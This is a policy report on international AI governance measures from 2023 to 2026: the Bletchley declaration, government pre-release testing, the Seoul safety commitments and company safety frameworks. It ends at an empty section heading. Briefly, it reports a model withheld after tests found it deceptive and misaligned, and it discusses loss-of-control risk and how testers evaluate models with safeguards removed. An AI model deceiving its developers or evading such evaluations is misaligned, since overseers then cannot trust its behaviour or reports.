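# Low-regret international AI measures: what states adopted, 2023–2026

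## What a low-regret measure is and how to judge adoption

Artificial intelligence became a subject of regular diplomacy in November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Since then governments have signed declarations, commissioned a joint scientific review and founded institutes that test AI models, and the United States and China have agreed to talk about accidents involving AI. Most of these measures cost little and oblige nobody to stop building anything. Their supporters tend to argue that they look worth having whether advanced AI proves easy or hard to keep under human control. A measure of this kind is low-regret, and the idea makes sense only because experts still disagree about how hard that control will be.

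### Alignment and its difficulty

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers already do a good deal of this, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. Alignment difficulty is how hard this will be once models are very capable, perhaps more capable than the people who check them. A supervisor who can spot an error in a summary she could have written herself may miss one in a research programme she cannot follow.

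Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why some specialists have grown more optimistic about alignment. Language models pick up a working sense of what people value from the vast amount of human writing they learn from. Researchers once feared they would have to instil this by trial and error. Developers also improve models in steps, so they can find and fix failures as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

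Others accept much of this but still worry. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the same outlet that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, expects a lot to break once they are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. So there is less disagreement about today's models than one might expect. The main dispute is over whether methods that work on a model people can check will still work on one they cannot, and how many failed attempts the world could survive.

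Experts disagree widely on that question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written on extinction risk from AI, argued in an August 2026 debate that current human institutions cannot align superhuman systems. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the British government's testing institute, signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the 111 did not know specific AI safety concepts, so part of the disagreement may come from unequal familiarity with the arguments. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

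New evidence does not settle the matter quickly, because each side can use it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Pessimists will cite the deception, while optimists will note that the tests caught it before release.

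### The test, with invented numbers

A low-regret measure leaves the world better off than it would be without the measure, whether alignment proves easy or hard. Suppose governments can choose one of three policies: do nothing, set up an incident channel (an agreed line for warning one another of serious events involving AI), or enforce a halt to development of the most capable models. The figures in the table are invented and in arbitrary units, and each counts both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy.

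| Policy | Loss if alignment is easy | Loss if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 50 |
| Incident channel | 1 | 40 |
| Enforced halt | 10 | 20 |

Doing nothing leads to a loss of 2 even if alignment is easy, because well-aligned systems still break down and governments still misread each other's accidents. The channel reduces that loss to 1, and if alignment is hard, it reduces the loss from 50 to 40. It passes because it does better than doing nothing in both cases. The halt is by far the best policy if alignment is hard, but it does not pass. If alignment is easy, the world loses 10 units, mostly because benefits arrive late, to avoid a loss of 2, and the governments that enforced the halt would regret it.

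Passing the test does not make a measure sufficient. With the channel in place, the hard case still brings a loss of 40. Nor does it make the measure the best one available, which a little algebra brings out. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected losses are then:

- doing nothing: 2 + 48*p*
- the channel: 1 + 39*p*
- the halt: 10 + 10*p*

The channel has a lower expected loss than doing nothing at every value of *p*, so people with opposite views about alignment can both support it. But once *p* exceeds 9/29, or about 31%, the halt has a lower expected loss than the channel. Anyone more pessimistic than that should prefer the halt if only one of the two is possible.

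"Regret" has a looser meaning in policy than in decision theory, because the policy term compares a measure only with its own absence. The minimax-regret rule in decision theory compares each option with the best one available in each case and selects the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. On these numbers, that is the halt, whose worst shortfall is 9, against 20 for the channel and 30 for doing nothing.

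The example also considers only the two extremes of alignment difficulty. Researchers often treat difficulty as a scale, as in *How difficult is AI alignment*, and a measure could pass at both ends and fail in the middle. The example treats an incident channel and a halt as alternatives, but two governments that have a channel can still agree on a halt later. Much of the argument about low-regret measures is about whether a modest step like a channel makes a more demanding one like a halt more or less likely.

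### Who argues for such measures, and which ones

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, makes a case of this kind. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody can predict its abilities or risks. They also assume that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on information and expertise. To illustrate the burden on companies, they estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which later lapsed, would have required about five companies to each send the US Commerce Department one email every few months. They accept that most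 of the preparation will prove redundant if AI progress stalls.

Their criterion, a gain in safety at negligible cost to innovation, is close but not identical to the low-regret test. Bullock (2026) came closer to that test in a shorter piece, arguing that the approach beats the status quo under most worldviews. He conceded that it will look too weak to a convinced advocate of strict regulation, and that a libertarian may see a government gaining a new tool and then looking for reasons to use it. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, the writer Benjamin Todd similarly looks for steps that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives.

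Winter and Bullock write mainly about what governments should do at home and with allies. Cooperation between rivals needs a further argument, since a measure that is a small burden for the world as a whole can still be a large one for one of the parties. The usual precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States shared the basic technology of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised firing of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union because an accidental Soviet launch would have been an American disaster too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that earlier contact between experts made the sharing possible, and that the lack of such contact later hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise favours identifying areas where cooperation is practical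 and benefits both sides over taking on all of AI governance at once.

Advocates usually put forward some version of the following measures.

- Shared scientific assessments. Researchers from many countries review published work, which gives away few secrets and leaves governments arguing from the same facts, whatever those facts turn out to be.
- Common testing methods. A sound test gives grounds for releasing a safe model and for holding back a dangerous one.
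- Safety frameworks and risk thresholds, which set out in advance what a developer will do if a model shows a dangerous capability. They cost little until a model crosses the line.
- Incident reporting and incident channels. Accidents happen in either case, and two governments can agree on definitions and contacts far more easily before a crisis than during one, which is the argument of Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.
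- Research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system or a data centre. Any later agreement would need it, and most of it does little to make AI more capable.
- Human control of nuclear launch decisions. A launch by machine error would be a catastrophe for every party, and the pledge gives up little except some speed.
- Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them also escapes whatever safeguards the developer has put in place, and securing them protects the developer's investment if the safeguards prove unnecessary.
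- Reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, which bring governments information at small cost to the companies.

Some of these measures are safer to share with a rival than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether each of four areas of cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or allow sabotage. It concludes that research on verification and work on shared protocols are better suited to cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Protocols mostly record what every party already knows, whereas a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain knowledge that a government wants to keep secret.

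### Hidden costs

The main objection to this approach is that measures that seem low-regret may have drawbacks the table omits. In the invented example, the channel beats doing nothing by 10 units if alignment is hard, but by only 1 if it is easy. An omitted drawback of 2 units would make the channel worse than doing nothing if alignment is easy, so it would fail the low-regret test.

Leaked knowledge is the most concrete of these risks. Safety techniques often make a model more useful as well. RAND notes that human feedback can train a model to follow one government's ideology as readily as another's values, and that people could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Safety measures may also encourage a rival to take more risks, as "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials declined to give permissive action links to Pakistan partly because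 they feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. The usual reply is to discuss risk management and incident reporting instead of technical methods. That prevents most of the leakage but is less effective against the added risk-taking, which RAND acknowledges some non-technical cooperation could also encourage. Drafting protocols doesn't avoid rivalry altogether either. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies have used international standard-setting to push their own interests.

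False reassurance is harder to measure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described how it might arise when AI agents carry out alignment research. The agents' work may contain errors that human reviewers tend to miss, and someone who combines even correct results wrongly may reach an overconfident safety assessment and unintentionally release a misaligned system. The parallel with diplomacy is loose, but a minister who can point to a summit text or a hotline may well feel that someone is dealing with the problem. In the worked example, if the channel leads governments to drop a halt that they would otherwise have enforced, and alignment is hard, the loss rises from 20 to 40. On that comparison the channel is no longer low-regret, so the verdict depends on what would have happened without it.

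Diverted effort raises the same difficulty. Governments have few officials who understand AI, and negotiating a declaration takes those officials away from other work. Winter and Bullock argue that with stakes this high, a 5% chance that a programme helps would justify its cost many times over. That argument addresses money but not officials' attention, which more funding can't quickly increase. Their better reply is that people who want stricter rules lose nothing by supporting modest ones while they keep campaigning. Some history supports this. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a security-policy centre in Geneva, states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime, and aviation and nuclear power had incident reporting before any treaty required it.

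Todd favours many of these steps but concedes that every intervention has drawbacks and "could easily make things worse". It is safer to require an argument that each measure is low-regret, given its design and the alternatives, than to assume this of a whole type of measure.

### From a text to a working measure

An incident channel that nobody answers saves none of the 10 units in the hard case. This report therefore divides adoption into four stages instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question.

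- Agreed: a text exists.
- Set up: a body or a procedure exists.
- In use: the body or procedure has produced or handled something.
- Checked: someone outside reports whether the parties keep to it.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing show how wide the gap between the second and third stages can be. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A later link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Such gaps have partly bureaucratic causes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process".

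The stages do not always come in order. An institute may test models before any international text mentions such testing. The stages also fit some measures better than others. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states declare common aims and then act separately, from collaboration, in which they act together, as when the British and American institutes jointly tested a model. Collaboration produces something outsiders can look for. A promise of restraint, such as keeping AI out of a launch decision, may produce nothing visible even when every party honours it. The closest available evidence is then a change in doctrine, orders or equipment that the state makes public.

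The text at the first stage may be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The parties must perform it in good faith. States usually accept that duty through a formal step such as ratification, and a party that breaches the treaty commits a legal wrong against the others. A non-binding declaration has states' political endorsement but creates no legal duty. Ministers can approve one at a two-day summit without a vote in parliament, and their successors can drop it as easily.

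A binding text does not guarantee that a measure lasts. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed type. The treaty was fully binding, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. While it lasted, the flights let each side see what the other was doing. A treaty that gives its members no way to observe one another may never get past the first stage, while a declaration can reach the fourth if someone outside government tracks it.

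## Bletchley 2023: the declaration and the promise of government testing

Governments issued three texts on advanced AI within four days in the autumn of 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The next day, ten companies and a smaller group of states backed government testing of new models. None of the three texts is legally binding, and they have fared differently since.

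### The G7 code and the reports to the OECD

The code grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency that year. Its guidance is for developers, who should look for risks before and after they release a system, share information about incidents, and tell the public what the system can and cannot do.

At first the G7 had no way to tell who followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, its members asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, to create a system for monitoring voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened the system on 7 February 2025. Developers answer questions about how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and the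 OECD posts the answers online. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that promised to take part, seven Japanese and six American. Meta and xAI, which both backed government testing at Bletchley, are not among them.

Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, and the OECD published them in April 2025, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Developers can file at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year. The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June 2026 and encouraged developers to file by 1 September to be included in its next analytical review.

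Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the scheme a significant advance and found that the first round had helped the companies both internally and in their dealings with others. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records similar feedback from participants. Both findings concern what companies gain from writing the reports, which is weaker evidence that the code changes how anyone builds a model. The companies also report on themselves, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes the OECD's warning that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The code is therefore in use but has not reached the checked stage, because readers have no independent account to compare the reports with.

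### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, as did India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, among others (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Russia is not listed. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29.

The signatories placed the gravest risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. They saw risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation, and they accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".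 The declaration also has a paragraph on more familiar problems such as bias, privacy and fairness.

The declaration gives no estimate of how likely these risks are. Governments that feared loss of control above all could therefore endorse the same text as governments that thought it far-fetched but were concerned about hackers. This makes the declaration a fair example of a low-regret text.

The commitments are modest. The countries agreed to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to develop risk-based policies at home, with more openness from companies, better evaluation methods and more expertise inside government, while accepting that national approaches may differ. They resolved to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility"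 for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Separately, they agreed to back an independent report on the state of the science.

The declaration contains much less than a treaty, or even a detailed political agreement. It has no secretariat, budget or procedure for reporting progress, and its only deadline is the 2024 meeting. It sets no risk threshold and does not mention military uses of AI. It qualifies its undertakings five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". This looseness is probably one reason Beijing and Washington could both accept it.

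The declaration is still at the first stage, "agreed". Some of what it called for went further, including the 2024 summit in Seoul and the scientific report, but those are separate measures with their own records. An outsider could confirm that the countries met again in 2024, but it is much harder to say what would breach the rest of the declaration.

### The testing statement

The document on testing is narrower and more demanding. It is a chair's statement, in which the British hosts wrote up what the session had agreed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

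Neither China nor any Chinese company took part, although China had endorsed the declaration a day earlier. Of the 28 countries that endorsed it, 18 were not on the list. The statement describes future cooperation between governments "with aligned interests", which suggests that the hosts never meant to include everyone.

Its central idea is that outsiders should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Until then, companies had mostly judged their own models, and a UK government press release presented the change as a move away from leaving that judgement solely to them. Each government recognised that it had a growing role, under its own laws, in seeing that models developed in its country are externally evaluated. It planned to share the results with countries where the model would be released, if it could do so safely. Governments also planned to work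 towards common methods and, in time, shared standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as its contribution. The institute's first task was to be ready for the models due in 2024.

The companies agreed that testing by governments mattered, but they did not promise to hand over any particular model by any particular date, or for any length of time. The division of labour had another consequence that drew little notice in 2023. Nine of the ten companies are American or American-owned (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google), so the developer's own government would nearly always be that of the United States. Britain was championing a practice in which it would depend on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as it turned out, on the consent of their government.

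### American testing, from voluntary agreements to an executive order

Government testing started slowly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Both tests assessed the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

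Government testing continued after the change of administration in Washington, but on new terms. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. The 40 seem to include tests on models already on the market, so the number of pre-release tests is smaller. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities,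 such as helping with an attack, that a model's refusals could otherwise hide.

The next step was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
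2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides by means of a classified benchmark of hacking ability, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. Developer and government together choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences, for instance in critical infrastructure.

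The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the previous draft allowed 90 days and that an early, unsigned version would have made the vetting mandatory. The order's scope is also narrower than the one agreed at Bletchley. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology, or only because it escaped its operators' control, would not qualify. CAISI can still examine such a model under its own agreements.

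An administration official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publishing the benchmark's hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test, but those reasons for secrecy do not obviously apply to the rest of the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch an error, and that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are not public. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI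 developers, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. Using the centres would take more time and money, though the proposed ones already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities.

The civilian centre has weakened. It has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think closeness to the president could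 bring the centre more money and attention.

Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Agents carry out long tasks on their own, so checking only the final result, such as whether a flight was booked, can miss a serious mistake made along the way. The 2023 statement committed governments to advancing the science of evaluation, but $10 million a year does not fund much of that work.

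### Britain's access in 2026

Britain's institute has more money but no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and says only legislation could end its reliance on the companies' goodwill.

In September 2026 not every company extended that goodwill. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that according to Anthropic no organisation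 outside the United States had access to the model.

De Zoete wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on 22 September, according to ITPro. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold such models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official quoted by Mint called the request standing policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard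 to reconcile with Britain's early access to Astra, unless the American review of Astra had already finished. Earlier in the year, the American government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

The official's explanation was that Washington wanted to secure American systems first. This is plausible, because in April an earlier Mythos model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and browsers. Those who get such a model first can find and repair weaknesses before others learn of them, so early access is useful for more than judging the model's safety. British officials quoted in the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

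The request is at least partly compatible with the 2023 statement, which gave the developer's own government the leading role. But the participants also planned to work together and share results, and asking companies to keep a model from an ally's testers goes against the spirit of that plan, even if it breaks no promise.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the administration had reversed its position. Those 17 days don't measure the gap in access to Mythos 5.1, which had opened by the start of September. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. American developers may now share models early without falling foul of the administration, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration left this sharing voluntary, even though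 Trump's AI task force had just said that developers must report security incidents.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), so at least part of this testing followed the announcement. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and he did not claim that the arrangement was secure.

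Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access for its standing. They want it to help British testing firms win contracts, and to develop ways of verifying claims about AI and tracing what agents do. This work would be useful whatever Washington decides, but it cannot replace early access, because only a test before release can find a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the model.

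Government testing has reached the third stage, being in use, and has gone further than anything else that began at Bletchley. In both countries it depends on companies' consent, and the only published limit on how long it can last is the 30-day maximum in the American order. There is little sign of the fourth stage. Byrne's committee learned about Mythos 5.1 from de Zoete's letter, and the public learned of the White House request from journalists. No outside body regularly reports which models governments tested before release, or for how long.

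## Seoul 2024: company safety commitments and shared risk thresholds

The Bletchley testing statement left open what should happen when a test finds something dangerous. Companies and governments took up that question at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would decide in advance how much risk is too much and what it would do if that limit were reached. These commitments have led to a dozen published frameworks, and parts of them are now law in several places. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but they have not published a proposal.

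### What the companies promised

The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain the main promises. Each company undertook to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them;
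3. explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below it.

In the other paragraphs, companies agreed to assign responsibility and resources for this work and to report on it publicly, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks. The only commitment with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

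Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government as appropriate. Under a definition at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, sets no penalties, and creates no body to rule on whether a company has kept its commitments.

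Most of these promises place little burden on companies, which only have to test, document and publish. The last one is a heavy burden, because a company loses the most from a halt when it has built its most capable model. Like the enforced halt in the invented example, it is not a low-regret measure.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit. The UK government updated the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table sorts all 20 companies by whether they had published a framework for severe risks by late 2025, based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

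| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the 20 companies kept the promise. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published anything that fulfilled the promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

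Companies that missed the deadline have mostly not caught up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and the total was still 12 that December. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) had still not published frameworks by early June 2026.

The Seoul commitments can have prompted at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. Nobody knows how many of the other nine companies would have followed those three without the commitments.

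### How outsiders scored the frameworks

It is easy to check that a company has published a framework, but harder to judge whether the framework contains what the company promised. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research non-profit. They scored the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. For each of the 780 scores, they gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

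Their ideal framework is a series of steps that an outsider with the numbers could follow. The company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks one measure that indicates the risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and another that indicates how well its safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. If the risk measure passes a set level, the safeguard measure must pass its own set level too. If it can't, the company stops.

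The companies' frameworks scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall could be made up without new science. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria, so they didn't meet the Seoul requirement that it be possible to tell when a model has breached them. Most frameworks had almost no process for finding unfamiliar dangers, and their mitigations for loss of control were mainly descriptions of research still to be done.

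The criteria behind these percentages come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a field this young. They scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

The newest assessment of the companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers nine of them. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, based on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The institute then averaged the grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The four companies with no published framework got D-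 or F.

The institute also records how far each signatory has implemented its framework. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. At least for Anthropic, the rating is the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

The institute's grades also call for caution because it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of its graders share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the index, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.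 The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel did the grading. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate studies would give.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic had the strongest framework by both measures, but in February 2026 it removed its most binding commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

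The argument for such a change has some force. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the careful company will have given up its influence for little gain in safety. The opposing argument is that every company can reason this way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that strict rules lapse whenever a competitor's are looser, which encourages a collective race to the bottom. Four of the nine leading developers have no published framework, so a company could easily cite a competitor's laxity to justify relaxing its own rules.

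The reviewers also found that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided an earlier commitment to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own. The four highest-ranked companies, including Anthropic, had all retreated on the same point. They largely kept, and in places extended, the less demanding parts of their frameworks, such as testing and disclosure.

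It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. The text contains no exception for competition, and its promise not to develop a model in the extreme case is unqualified. But companies may revise their approach to all eight paragraphs if they explain why, and a company that sets its own thresholds can change them. A company could therefore argue that it has followed the revision procedure. A critic could reply that the promise means little if the company may rewrite it when such a model arrives, and the commitments give no one the job of settling the dispute.

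In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each attached conditions, mainly that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms they could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

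### One threshold in use: OpenAI and hacking

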